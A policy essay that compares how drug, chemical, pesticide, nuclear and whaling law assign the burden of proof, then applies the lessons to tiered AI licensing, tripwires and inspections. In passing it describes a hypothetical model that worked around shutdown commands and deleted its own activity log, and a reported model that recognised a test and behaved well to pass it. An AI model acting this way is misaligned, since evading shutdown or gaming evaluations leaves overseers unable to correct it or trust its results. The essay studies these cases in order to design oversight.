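Legislators already assign the burden of proof differently for similar things. An American company that wants to sell a new drug must show that the drug is safe and effective, but if it sells a herbal pill as a dietary supplement, the government must show that the pill is unsafe. Laws on chemicals, pesticides, nuclear power and whaling contain similar divisions, and companies and governments have had decades to work out which category suits them.

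| Field | Stricter rule | Looser rule | What brings a case under the looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs and supplements | The maker must show that a new drug is safe and effective | The government must show that a supplement is adulterated | The use the maker intends and claims |
| US industrial chemicals, 1976 to 2016 | Officials could restrict a new chemical that "may present" an unreasonable risk if they lacked information | Officials had to show that an existing chemical did or would present such a risk | Being on the market before official reviews began |
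| US pesticides and other chemicals | The seller must persuade officials to keep a pesticide on sale | The government must show that an industrial chemical is dangerous | Selling the chemical for something other than killing pests |
| US nuclear power | An applicant must prove its case for a licence | Whoever wants an order against a licence holder must prove the case for it | Already holding a licence |
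| Whaling | Commercial whaling is banned | A government may permit its nationals to kill whales for research | The purpose the government states |

### Drugs and supplements

Whether a product is a drug in American law depends largely on what its seller intends it to do. The definition in the U.S. Code (2011) covers articles intended to treat or prevent disease, so a capsule sold to cure arthritis is a drug, while the same capsule sold to "support healthy joints" can be a supplement. The drug needs clinical trials and official approval before sale, and the supplement usually needs neither. The seller can therefore shift the burden of proof by changing a few words on the label, although a company generally can't sell an ingredient as a supplement if officials first approved it as a drug.

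Under a 1994 law, now part of *21 USC 342*, the U.S. government must prove every element needed to show that a supplement is adulterated, the legal term for unfit to sell. Courts decide the question afresh instead of deferring to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A lawyer whose white paper is featured in SupplySide Supplement Journal's *FD&C* points out that the government has the same burden for ordinary food. The judges in *United States v. An Article of Food* likewise noted that the FDA can condemn a food as poisonous only if it proves its case by a preponderance of the evidence. Congress thus chose to treat supplements like food, although many people take them for the reasons they take medicine.

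Before 1994, officials could also reclassify products. In the case just mentioned, the government argued that the main ingredient of a supplement called Aangamik 15 was a food additive. Sellers of additives need official approval unless experts generally recognise the substance as safe, so missing evidence counted against the maker. A federal judge ruled for the government in 1980. The 1994 law prevented this by taking dietary ingredients out of the additive category. When a product's category determines who carries the burden of proof, each side will argue for the category that puts the burden on the other.

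The 1994 law is stricter about new ingredients. A supplement with a new ingredient counts as adulterated unless the ingredient can reasonably be expected to be safe (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2019). The government still carries the burden, but it only has to show that good evidence of safety is missing, which is much easier than proving harm. Drafters in other fields can also leave the burden on the government and change the fact it has to prove.

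That device doesn't keep a product off the shelves, because the maker only has to notify the FDA before selling a new ingredient. In 2013 USPlabs was selling OxyElite Pro, a supplement that contained aegeline. Amid an outbreak of liver injuries, the FDA told the company that nobody had proved aegeline safe, according to SupplySide Supplement Journal's *Justice Department, USPlabs Haggle over DSHEA in Criminal Case*. USPlabs said it knew of no safety concerns but agreed to stop using the ingredient. The FDA had a fairly easy legal case but made it only after people had fallen ill.

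The government took much longer to deal with ephedra, a herb containing stimulants that people took to lose weight. The FDA was warning consumers about some ephedra products by 1996 and proposed limits on the dose in 1997. It withdrew the proposed limits in 2000, after congressional auditors questioned the evidence behind them, and companies kept selling ephedra. The FDA published its final rule, which declared such supplements an unreasonable risk, on 11 February 2004 (*Hi-Tech Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Crawford*), almost seven years after its first proposal.

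Even then, the ban was in doubt, because the legal test was a supplement's risk under the conditions of use on its label. Emord, the law firm for the supplement maker Nutraceutical, argued that its client's product supplied at most 10 milligrams of ephedra's stimulants a day and that the FDA had no evidence of harm at that dose. A federal judge in Utah agreed. If that reading had survived, a maker faced with evidence of harm at 10 milligrams a day could have cut the dose to 9 and demanded new proof. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 2006, and the ban stood.

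The statute also gives the health secretary an emergency power to declare that a supplement poses an imminent hazard. The secretary must make the declaration personally, so use of the power depends on the secretary's willingness to take the blame for a mistake. The secretary must then promptly begin a formal hearing to confirm or withdraw the declaration. The FDA banned ephedra through ordinary rulemaking instead.

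### Old and new chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 set different burdens for restricting new industrial chemicals and those already on the market. *Chemical Regulation* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, compares the two. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could restrict a new chemical if it had too little information to judge the effects and the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk". For a chemical already on the market, the EPA needed a reasonable basis to conclude that it "presents or will present" such a risk, and then had to choose the least burdensome adequate remedy.

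Suppose two solvents each have one worrying animal study and no other data. One went on sale in 1970, and the maker of the other notified the EPA in 1990. The lack of data would make it easier for the EPA to restrict the 1990 solvent but harder to restrict the 1970 one.

About 62,000 chemicals were on the market when the EPA began its reviews in 1979. Before the agency could order a company to test one, it had to show that existing data were insufficient and that the chemical either might be dangerous or was reaching people or the environment in large amounts. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* found that the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000. By 1994, according to GAO, the agency had reviewed the risks of about 2 per cent of them and issued rules to control five, a total that GAO found unchanged in 2009.

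The law exempted old chemicals without any finding that they were safe. Bergeson and Engler (2026) note in *TSCA Chemical Safety* that the EPA never affirmatively reviewed existing chemicals as a condition of their staying on the market. The exemption may also have discouraged safer products, because a company that replaced an old solvent with a new one faced a review it could otherwise avoid.

#### The asbestos ban

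The EPA began work on asbestos in 1979, reviewed over a hundred studies, and in 1989 banned almost all asbestos products in stages. It expected to save 148 or 202 lives, depending on whether it discounted future benefits, at a cost of 450 to 800 million dollars. The Fifth Circuit struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

The federal appeals court accepted that asbestos is toxic, but held that the EPA "bears a heavier burden" when it seeks a ban than when it seeks a milder control. The statute required the least burdensome adequate measure, so the EPA had to show that none of the milder options in the law, such as warning labels or limits on quantity, would be adequate. It had only compared the effects of a ban with those of adding no new rules. It had also failed to study the dangers of substitutes, despite credible evidence that asbestos-free brakes could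 cause more road deaths.

The judges also assessed the ban one product at a time. On the EPA's overall figures, the ban would have cost roughly $2 million to $5 million per life saved, but for asbestos pipe alone the figure was $43 million to $76 million. A drafter who wants courts to judge a ban as a whole should say so in the statute.

The EPA argued that it could ban products that had no substitute yet, because it would grant waivers if no substitute appeared. The judges rejected this because anyone who wanted a waiver would have to persuade the EPA to grant it. Under a statute like this one, an agency can't make a broad ban easier to justify by adding exceptions. Congress can avoid the problem by writing the ban into the statute, so no agency has to defend it in court.

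The ban survived only for products that nobody was making, importing or processing in the United States when the rule appeared. EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices* describes the remaining ban as one on new uses. A company could keep selling asbestos pipe but couldn't put asbestos into a new kind of product, even a less dangerous one. Rothschild (2024) writes that people long considered the statute a dead letter, and that after 1991 the EPA never again tried to use its old power to prohibit a chemical.

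#### The 2016 reform and the European approach

Congress rewrote the law in an act that President Obama signed on 22 June 2016, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The reform dropped the "least burdensome" test and set deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals, starting with ten. It also requires companies to wait for a formal decision from the EPA before they start making a new chemical. Under the original law, they could start 90 days after notifying the agency if it did nothing.

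Agency delays therefore hold up new chemicals, while old ones stay on sale until their reviews are finished. GAO expected the EPA to keep struggling to recruit enough staff to meet its deadlines for both.

In 2024, 45 years after it began work on asbestos, the EPA issued a rule under the reformed law to phase out the remaining uses. The rule bans making, processing, distributing and commercially using chrysotile, or white asbestos (Washington Examiner, *Trump administration backs off asbestos rule repeal*). The Trump administration said it would delay and review the rule, then changed its mind three weeks later (E&E News, *EPA upholds Biden-era asbestos ban*). The appeals court that had rejected the 1989 ban heard challenges to the new one on 1 June 2026. The judges appeared ready to side with the EPA and asked mainly whether the challengers had the right to sue (Borst 2026, *EPA defends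 Biden-era asbestos ban in court*).

The European Union's REACH regulation, which took effect on 1 June 2007, requires companies to provide safety data on both old and new chemicals once they produce more than a set volume. To go on using a chemical of very high concern, a company generally has to show that it can adequately control the risks. If it can't, it may get an authorisation only if the benefits to society exceed the risks and no suitable alternative exists.

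REACH phased in many of its duties for existing chemicals over 11 years, whereas the American law had exempted those chemicals indefinitely. GAO compared the two laws only a few months after REACH took effect, so its report is evidence of how the European system was meant to work, not of how well it worked.

### Splitting the burden in one hearing

American pesticide law divides the burden of proof within a single hearing. When the EPA seeks to cancel a company's registration to sell a weedkiller, federal regulations (eCFR) require whoever wants the cancellation to first present "an affirmative case" for it (the burden of production). Whoever defends the registration bears the burden of persuasion. The company therefore keeps its registration if the EPA presents nothing substantial, but loses it if the evidence on each side is equally strong.

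Splitting the burden of proof spares the company from having to answer a bare suspicion and protects the public when the evidence is close. Since the 1976 chemicals law doesn't cover pesticides, a compound could lose its registration as a weedkiller on evidence that would have left it on sale as an industrial solvent.

The pesticide maker Velsicol challenged this arrangement in the 1970s. In an opinion reprinted in the Environmental Law Reporter (1977), a federal appeals court held that general administrative law did not forbid putting the burden of persuasion on a company that opposes an order, and that the pesticide statute settled the question in any case. In 1994 the Supreme Court disagreed about the general law, holding that it puts the burden of persuasion on whoever seeks the order unless a statute provides otherwise. An American drafter who wants to split the burden should therefore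 do it in the statute rather than leave it to an agency's rules.

Regaining a lost registration is much harder than keeping one. Under another rule in the eCFR, the company must prove that substantial new evidence exists and that it requires officials to reverse or modify their decision. A narrow win at the original hearing would have let the company keep its registration, but the same evidence would not be enough to regain it a year later.

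A weedkiller normally stays on sale during a cancellation hearing, which may take years, so the EPA can ask for a suspension in the meantime. The Code of Federal Regulations again requires the side that wants the suspension to present its case first. In an emergency, the EPA can issue the suspension order before any hearing.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, sets the burden of proof for both licences and halts in one sentence. According to the NRC's *Burden of proof*, a page last updated in 2018, the burden falls on the applicant or on whoever proposes an order, unless the presiding officer decides otherwise. If nobody is sure that a cooling pump would survive an earthquake, the doubt counts against a company still applying for its licence, but once the plant is running it counts against the officials who want to shut it down.

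Local residents and campaigners may also object to a licence. Grandey (1974), in *Public Intervention in Administrative Licensing and the Burden of Proof*, complained that almost a century of administrative law had produced no settled way to divide the burden between applicants and objectors. The NRC later settled the question for one kind of dispute, over extra storage for spent fuel. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Burden of proof* (2010), anyone who asks for a full hearing must show that one is needed. The applicant then loses if the matter stays in doubt, so objectors don't have to prove that the storage is dangerous.

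### Permits for research whaling

In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice considered a moratorium with a permit exception. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, through which governments jointly manage whaling, had set commercial catch limits at zero. The whaling convention still let each government give its nationals permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" and sell the meat. The moratorium began to bind Japan after the 1986–87 season, and the next season Japan started a research programme that killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. In 2005 Japan replaced it with a larger programme, JARPA II.

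Australia sued Japan in 2010, arguing that the research was a guise for commercial whaling. It quoted a Japanese official who had said in 1983 that the goal was to ensure "that our whaling can continue in some form or another". Japan answered that the moratorium rested on a lack of data about whale stocks, so it had to collect some. Both accounts could be true. Japan had a reason to do research because the moratorium was open to review on the best scientific advice, and whalers could profit if the research killed more whales than the science needed.

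Japan issued the permits to an institute that it subsidised and supervised, and no independent body had to approve them. The Commission's Scientific Committee reviewed the plans beforehand but couldn't block them. When its members disagreed, it generally didn't adopt the majority view, and Japan could go ahead.

The judges looked to Japan, as "the authorizing State", to explain the objective basis for its decision. Australia, as the accuser, might have expected to bear the burden of proving that the permits were not for science, just as Argentina had to prove its claims about the pulp mill. The judges held that whether the permits were for science could not depend simply on Japan's perception, and then asked whether the programme's design was reasonable in relation to its stated aims.

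Japan's explanations were inadequate. It never fully justified its target of about 850 minke whales a year, and it killed only about 450 a year on average without revising its aims or the target. Its plan relied on killing three species, but in seven seasons it took 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. After killing some 3,600 minke whales, Japan could cite two peer-reviewed papers, one using data from seven whales and the other from two.

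The International Court of Justice held by twelve votes to four that the permits fell outside the research exception. The judges wrote that the evidence "does not establish" that the design was reasonable, so gaps in the evidence counted against Japan. In practice, Japan had to show that its permits were for science, although the judges never said they were shifting the burden. An article on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog calls this an "inversion of the burden of proof" and accepts that the Court could have explained it better. Judge Owada objected in his dissent that international law presumes states act in good faith. *Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* argues that reviewing a research plan was the Scientific Committee's job, but the Committee cannot refuse a permit, which makes its review a weaker check.

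A treaty drafter shouldn't count on judges to repeat this. The text could require any government that grants an exception to show that the activity meets the conditions. Because the judgment came more than eight years after JARPA II began, the text could also let an independent body decide whether the conditions are met before the activity starts. *ICJ Halts Antarctic Whaling* (2015) is subtitled "Japan Starts Again", and Japan's ships returned to the Antarctic in the 2015–16 season under a new research programme with a smaller catch. In 2019 Japan left the convention and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

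### How far the cases apply to AI

Exempting existing products is probably less dangerous for AI than it was for chemicals. A chemical's age has little to do with its toxicity, but an older AI model is usually less capable than a newer one, so Scher and colleagues have a good reason to leave existing models in use. That reason weakens if someone finds a way to make an old model much more capable. A drafter could copy the 2016 chemicals reform and set deadlines for reviewing exempt models.

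Relabelling is easiest where the boundary depends on a stated purpose. A seller could relabel a drug as a supplement, and a government could issue a permit that classed whaling as research. A FLOP count would be harder to relabel, but the exceptions to a compute cap would be easier to misuse, because MIRI's draft would allow larger runs for medical technology and safety evaluations. Officials could apply the whaling judges' test by asking whether the size of a run fits its stated aim. If a company wanted 10^26 FLOP to study a kind of deception that already appears in models trained with 10^24, it would have to explain the extra compute, as Japan had to explain its 850 whales.

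The timetables in these cases would be far too slow for AI. The EPA spent ten years writing its first asbestos rule, and Australia's lawsuit took three years and ten months. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold each year, it would fall about 67-fold over a lawsuit as long as Australia's. By the judgment, the developer would have replaced the disputed model several times, and the ruling might not apply to its successors. A 1980 asbestos study was still useful evidence in 2024 because asbestos doesn't change, but test results for an AI model may be out of date after its next update.

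The regulators could also learn from harm that had already happened. Workers had developed lung disease from asbestos, and people had fallen ill after taking supplements. The government acted late, but it could still prevent later injuries. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, nobody could use the evidence to prevent another escape. The cases are therefore a poor guide to how a burden on the regulator would work when the first harm might leave no chance to prevent more.

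The ephedra and asbestos cases also give a one-sided picture of the harm. A loose rule that fails leaves victims and often leads to a lawsuit, but when a strict rule fails, a patient may die while a useful drug awaits approval, and her family may never learn that the drug existed. Because people harmed by excessive caution rarely appear in the record, a drafter can't work out from these cases which mistake is worse for AI.

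The burden of proof was only one cause of the EPA's poor record. Companies claimed that much of their data was confidential, and the agency had too few staff to challenge many of these claims. The staffing problems continued after the 2016 reform, so a legislature that copied the reform for AI would also have to pay for enough reviewers.

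## Testing a layered regime for gaps and contradictions

Companies and governments took years to find the weak points in the laws on supplements, chemicals and whaling. A drafter can find many such points before a law takes effect by checking what outcome the same evidence would produce under each tier.

### The test

The evidence may show that an activity is safe, show that it is dangerous, or leave the question unresolved. If the licence requires proof of safety, the tiers respond as follows.

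| Evidence | Ban | Licence | Tripwire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown safe | Governments can lift the ban | The authority grants a licence | Work continues |
| Unresolved | The ban stays | The authority refuses | Work continues |
| Shown dangerous | The ban stays | The authority refuses | Work stops |

The tiers disagree only where the evidence is unresolved, as it is for the model that worked around shutdown commands.

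A licence that certifies only compliance, like the one in the MIRI draft, changes the third column. An applicant with complete records may then get a licence in all three rows, unless an inspector uses her discretion to refuse. A developer could get a licence for a model that someone has already shown to be dangerous, and the regulator would then have to halt it. A drafter can prevent this by barring licences for anything that would set off a tripwire.

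The disagreement in the middle row isn't a contradiction in itself. Suppose one company wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP and another runs a small licensed translation program. A drafter can sensibly let doubt stop the training run but not the program, because a mistake about the run could do far more harm. The difference becomes a contradiction when the same activity can get both treatments. To check a draft for this, a reader can:

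1. Write down what every rule does in each row of the table, including what happens if the deciding body is deadlocked or silent.
2. Mark each pair of rules that give different results.
3. Ask whether one activity can fall under both rules at once.
4. Ask whether an activity can pass from one rule to the other although nobody has learned anything new about it and the developer hasn't changed it.

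In the MIRI draft, the free zone for small training runs overlaps with the restrictions on research. Article IV lets anyone carry out a training run below 10^22 FLOP without oversight or approval. Article VIII restricts research into much better ways of training general-purpose AI, however small the experiment, and the technical body can classify such research as banned. An engineer who tests a better training method with 10^21 FLOP therefore complies with Article IV but may be breaking Article VIII. Scher and colleagues presumably want the research ban to prevail, and adding "subject to Article VIII" to the free zone would make that clear.

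Keep the Future Human avoids a similar overlap between licence and ban, because a model that qualifies for the top tier leaves the lower ones. But its cap on running speed can move a model between tiers. For a model that works at a steady rate, the essay's technical supplement measures speed as roughly the total speed of the cluster running it. A company with an approved safety case could therefore enter the banned tier by adding chips to serve more customers. That result makes sense if the drafter thinks more copies of a model are more dangerous. If she worries only about single, very fast systems, she should measure the compute behind one copy.

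Two reasonable thresholds can also contradict each other. If a law used both thresholds from the error-cost example, 1 per cent for a month's pause and 10 per cent for a permanent refusal, the authority could license a model at 8 per cent and pause it an hour later on the same evidence. Before pausing licensed work, the regulator should therefore need evidence that the licensing authority didn't have.

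### A model that could no longer get a licence

Suppose a law grants a licence if the probability that a model is dangerous is below 10 per cent, and lets the regulator stop a licensed model once that probability is above 50 per cent. Officials put a new customer-service model at 8 per cent, so its developer gets a licence. A month later, an inspector finds that the model has deleted part of its own activity log. Officials think that 23 per cent of dangerous models would do this, but so would 8 per cent of harmless ones, because of ordinary software faults. The probability that the model is dangerous is now

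(0.08 × 0.23) / (0.08 × 0.23 + 0.92 × 0.08) = 0.0184 / 0.0920 = 20%

The developer couldn't get a licence for this model today, but the tripwire doesn't stop it. A competitor that applies now with an identical model and an identical gap in its log is refused, even though the two companies differ only in when they applied.

This law fails the test on the day the first developer gets its licence. Nobody learns anything about the model that day, yet the probability of danger needed to keep it out of use rises from 10 to 50 per cent. If the inspector finds more log deletions, each independent of the others, the two companies fare as follows.

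| Log deletions found | Probability of danger | New applicant | Licence holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | Gets a licence | Continues |
| One | 20% | Gets a refusal | Continues |
| Two | 42% | Gets a refusal | Continues |
| Three | 67% | Gets a refusal | Has to stop |

The strength of a finding depends on how much more likely it is if the model is dangerous than if it is harmless. For the log deletion, the ratio is 23 to 8, or about 2.9. A finding with a ratio of 1.3 would have been enough to defeat the original application, but the regulator needs a combined ratio of 11.5 to raise the probability of danger from 8 to 50 per cent.

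The gap between the thresholds also gives developers a reason to apply early. A developer that expects unfavourable test results in six weeks is better off applying now, because the same results would harm it much less once it has a licence.

### Whether the tiers ask different questions

Someone defending this law could say that the two thresholds answer different questions. The licensing official decides whether the applicant has earned permission, while the regulator decides whether there is enough reason to take away something the developer and its customers already rely on. Similarly, a criminal court may acquit a man of assault and a civil court may then order him to pay for the same punch, because the civil court requires weaker proof and can't send him to prison.

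Peter Huber's *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers* (1983), an article in the American policy magazine *Regulation*, draws a related distinction between reducing old risks, such as those of driving or digging coal, and keeping out new ones, such as those of nuclear power or artificial food additives. It calls the two goals "distinct and often contradictory".

This defence works well when the questions really are different. A MIRI licence depends mainly on a run's size and methods, while a pause depends on what the model does. An official who pauses a licensed run doesn't contradict the inspectors who approved it, since they never said the model was safe.

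It works less well when the test in both tiers is how likely a model is to be dangerous, as in the customer-service example. The thresholds can then differ only because the losses differ. Under the error-cost rule, a 10 per cent threshold means that allowing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as refusing a safe one. A dangerous model does the same harm with or without a licence, so a 50 per cent threshold makes sense only if stopping a safe model that has a licence is nine times as bad as refusing to license it. That might be true of a model that runs a hospital's intensive care unit, but it is very unlikely to be true of one that answers questions about parcel deliveries.

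Leaving the model in use at a 20 per cent probability of danger is easier to defend. If refusing a safe model does 1 unit of harm, allowing a dangerous one does 9, and stopping a safe licensed model does x, the threshold for stopping a licensed model is x / (x + 9), which reaches 20 per cent when x is 2.25. A legislature could reasonably believe that withdrawing a safe product from paying customers is a little over twice as bad as never approving it. But a halt of a few days usually does less harm than a refusal, so customers' reliance is a weak argument against a low threshold for short halts.

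Reliance also grows over time. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (Wansley, 2016) argues that American agencies must meet a high information threshold before they can regulate, so they delay rules while a new technology's effects are uncertain, and the young industry consolidates and becomes politically entrenched. Its examples are fracking, e-cigarettes and autonomous vehicles. If AI law counts all the losses from a halt, a developer can raise the threshold for withdrawal by selling more. A drafter can limit this by fixing that threshold when the authority grants the licence.

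Huber drew his distinction to criticise federal health and safety regulation, which he argued obstructs new technology and often worsens the hazards it is supposed to prevent. The customer-service law could do the same. The developer couldn't get a licence to replace its old model with one that had a 12 per cent probability of danger, even though the old model could legally stay in use at 20 per cent. An exception for replacements would fix this, as long as the developer had to withdraw the old model at the same time.

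### Auditing the MIRI draft

In the MIRI draft, the outcome when evidence is unresolved depends largely on what happens if the United States and China interpret it differently.

| Decision | If the two governments disagree |
|---|---|
| Starting a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The run doesn't start |
| Pausing a run that is under way | The run continues |
| Restarting a paused run | The run stays paused |
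| Inspecting a suspected site | Nobody inspects it |
| Keeping an emergency cut in the cap after 30 days | The old cap returns |
| Using force against a suspected violator | Either country can act alone, and so can any other member |

In the first two rows, the same doubt has different effects before and after a run starts. A Chinese inspector who distrusts an American run can keep it from starting, but once it starts, she loses that power and the American government can veto a pause. Inspectors therefore have a reason to refuse borderline runs that they would allow if they could easily stop them later. A drafter could reduce this incentive by letting either inspector suspend her approval for a few days when new evidence appears.

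The technical body can also stop a run in two ways, each with a different burden of proof. A pause requires signs of worrying behaviour, while switching off the chips requires only doubt about what they are doing. Officials who fear a model but have seen nothing alarming may be tempted to find fault with the monitoring equipment to justify switching off the chips. The draft should say that doubts about a model's behaviour do not justify this.

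When an emergency change expires, an activity can move to a different tier without new evidence. If the Director-General cuts the cap to 3 × 10^23 FLOP because of a new training technique and one government refuses to extend the cut, a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP is banned on day 30 and eligible for approval on day 31, although the technique is as effective as before. If the cut lasted until both governments agreed to reverse it, one official could tighten the regime permanently. A compromise would be to let the cut lapse only if the government that opposes it gives its reasons in writing and the technical body has had a chance to respond.

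The inspection rule has the most worrying default. The draft lets a council member veto an inspection of its own territory, and it also requires the inspected country to approve the inspectors. The technical body is supposed to help governments keep lists of approved inspectors, but the draft has no rule for a country that rejects everyone on the list. A government that suspects a violation also cannot appeal beyond the council. By contrast, under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state whose doubts remain unresolved after 60 days can ask for a special session of the treaty's conference of all members.

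The draft makes it easier for a government to bomb a data centre than to inspect one. An inspection needs the consent of every council member, but a government can attack on its own judgment that it has "credible evidence". Inspections are one of the best ways to obtain such evidence. The error-cost rule recommends making inspection the easier option, because a mistaken search does much less harm than a mistaken attack. Scher and colleagues hope that the draft's deadlines, set in hours and days, are fast enough for governments to wait for a ruling before they act, but there may never be a ruling if one of the two council members is the accused.

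States have used force first even when an inspection was easier to get than it would be under the MIRI draft. On 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the town of Douma, a US-led coalition carried out airstrikes on Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have asked for a challenge inspection instead, and questions its choice of one of the targets. The convention's voting rule would have made such a request very hard to block. Under the MIRI draft, a single veto could have stopped it, giving the coalition a better excuse to attack.

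A drafter could allow force only after the accusing government has asked for an inspection and someone has refused or obstructed it, with an exception for emergencies in which a day's delay would be too long. A country that blocked an inspection of its own site would then lose some of its protection. The refusal shouldn't count as proof by itself, because a government may be hiding military secrets unrelated to AI.

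### How developers respond to mixed burdens

A developer usually gains by staying in a tier where someone else carries the burden of proof. It can do so by keeping its training runs just under a cap, by not running tests that could reveal danger, or by limiting the information it gives the licensing authority that a regulator could later use against it.

#### Staying under the cap

Scher and colleagues expect people to try to get around their limits. Their draft forbids governments to split up chip clusters so that the rules no longer cover them, and it restricts research into training methods designed to evade the compute thresholds. They also warn that an agreement limited to machine learning might encourage researchers to develop kinds of AI it doesn't cover.

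There appears to be no public record of a developer that sized a training run to stay under a legal threshold. The closest known case involves chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on processing speed and on how fast chips exchange data. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips that exchanged data slowly enough to stay under the limit. The US government rewrote the rule a year later to cover them, but DeepSeek had already bought H800s, which it used to train DeepSeek-V3, one of the models above the MIRI cap.

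Nvidia obeyed the rule as written, and so would a developer that trained at 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP under a cap of 10^24. Staying just under a cap does harm only if the cap is too high, perhaps because algorithms have improved since governments set it. An unusual number of runs just below 10^24 would be a useful warning that it is. Under the MIRI draft, officials could see such a cluster because developers must report those runs, but they would miss one just below 10^22, where developers don't have to report.

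#### Not running the test

Suppose a test flags 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of harmless ones, and officials think a model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. The chance that the test flags it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26 per cent. If the test flags the model, the chance that it is dangerous rises to 69 per cent. If it doesn't, the chance falls to about 3 per cent.

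An applicant under the 10 per cent threshold wants to run this test, because it can't get a licence without it and has a 74 per cent chance of a good result. A licence holder under the 50 per cent tripwire doesn't want to run it, because it can already carry on as it is and the test would only add a 26 per cent chance of having to stop. A developer could therefore lose its incentive to run the test once it gets a licence.

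People do avoid information for reasons like this. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) summarises experiments with versions of the dictator game, in which one participant decides how to share money with another. When the effect on the other person was uncertain, participants used the uncertainty as an excuse to choose selfishly while appearing fair. The paper also describes research on people who put off learning things that would create obligations.

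These experiments are about individuals, so they are weak evidence about AI companies. There appears to be no documented case of a developer skipping a safety test to avoid a legal burden, though skipped tests rarely leave a record. Developers have also published results that hurt them, as OpenAI did when it announced its doubts about Astra. But OpenAI chose the consequences itself, and companies might be less open if a regulator could use such results to shut down a product.

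#### Withholding evidence

An applicant must submit enough evidence to get a licence, but anything more may help a regulator halt the work later. Suppose the company whose model worked around shutdown commands needs 2,000 clean test runs for its licence. It has run 5,000, and both incidents happened in the last 3,000. If it submits only the first 2,000, it gets the licence and the regulator has no evidence to start an inquiry with.

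Nobody seems to have shown that an AI developer has done this. Kierans and colleagues complain that labs disclose too little for outsiders to check their claims. This is consistent with developers doing it, but companies also withhold information to protect trade secrets.

Other areas of law already deal with hidden evidence. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) discusses how a copyright owner could prove that a developer trained a model on tainted data when only the developer has the records, and points to American law on patented manufacturing processes. Under that law, once the patent owner makes a threshold showing, the accused manufacturer has to prove that it used a different process. Courts may also draw an adverse inference, assuming that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to keep or produce it. An AI law could apply the same inference to any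 test that a licence holder ran but didn't report.

### Repairs and what they cost

#### A duty to justify the licence again

The most direct repair for the customer-service law is to make the developer defend its licence again when important new evidence appears. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares aviation certification with AI governance, argues that whoever deploys a system should have to prove that its approval is still valid, whereas people in AI now assume a deployment is valid until something goes wrong. It also argues that anyone writing a governance document should declare at that point what evidence will show compliance. A licence could likewise list findings, such as a deleted log, that oblige the developer to report them and defend the licence again.

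If the developer had to stay below the original 10 per cent, a model licensed at 8 per cent could lose its licence over a trivial finding. A threshold of 20 per cent for existing licences would prevent most such losses, and it matches the view that withdrawing a safe model is about 2.25 times as bad as refusing one. The gap between new and existing models would remain, but it would be much smaller and the legislature could explain it.

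The duty also makes testing less attractive. If the developer of the 8 per cent model ran the test described above, it would face a 16 per cent chance of a result that raised the probability of danger to 44 per cent. The developer could ignore that result under the 50 per cent tripwire, but would lose its licence under a 20 per cent threshold. A legislature that adopts this repair therefore needs to make the important tests compulsory.

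#### Splitting the burden at the tripwire

The law could instead split the burden of proof, as American pesticide law does. The regulator would first have to produce substantial new evidence of danger, and the developer would then have to persuade an independent tribunal that the model was safe enough. In the customer-service example, the log deletion would probably be enough to start the process. The developer could end it by showing that a faulty software update had caused the deletion.

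Requiring the developer to explain the deletion works best when the developer can find out why it happened. If nobody can explain it, the developer loses, and the tripwire in effect bans models with unexplained faults. Officials could also use a weak opening requirement to harass a company they dislike, unless they have to show the tribunal their evidence.

A duty to justify the licence again requires the developer to come forward, so it doesn't depend on the regulator noticing anything. This makes it better suited to evidence that only the developer sees, while a split burden suits evidence from outsiders, such as customers or researchers.

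#### Halts that expire

A short halt gives the regulator time to investigate, but when it expires the activity goes from forbidden to permitted. To pass the test, the law has to explain what changed. A good investigation that finds nothing is itself new evidence. Suppose the model is at 20 per cent, and a 14-day investigation would find proof of danger in 60 per cent of dangerous models and never in harmless ones. If it finds nothing, the probability of danger falls to

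(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) = 0.08 / 0.88 = 9%

The model would then qualify for a new licence. If the investigation would find only 20 per cent of dangerous models, finding nothing lowers the probability that this model is dangerous only to about 17 per cent. The model goes back into use, although a new applicant would still be refused. The investigation has to catch at least 56 per cent of dangerous models to lower the probability to 10 per cent.

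Expiry is thus easier to defend when the regulator has skilled staff and full access to the model. The MIRI draft's 30-day limit doesn't require anyone to investigate. A law could instead end a halt after 14 days or once the regulator has completed a stated set of checks, whichever is later, with a fixed maximum so that she can't prolong it by working slowly.

#### Compulsory tests

If every licence holder has to run the same tests on the same schedule and report all the results, no developer can gain by staying ignorant. The tests cost money, and some harmless models will get bad results. In the example above, one in ten would each time, so here too a second test should have to confirm any bad result.

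Tests help only if dangerous models do worse on them than safe ones. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a case in which Claude 3.7 recognised that it was being tested and decided not to misbehave. If a dangerous model can always do this, a good result leaves the probability of danger at its starting value of 8 per cent. The paper suggests using game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to check the reasoning in safety cases that rely on tests. In practice, a reviewer would ask whether a dangerous model could have produced the same result by detecting the test and behaving well to pass it. If so, she should give the result no weight.

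Reports from outside the laboratory are harder for a model to predict. Scholefield and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report harm caused by AI and giving citizens a way to report it too. They hope this will raise awareness of the risks. A regulator could also use the reports to check a developer's test results.

#### One scale of risk

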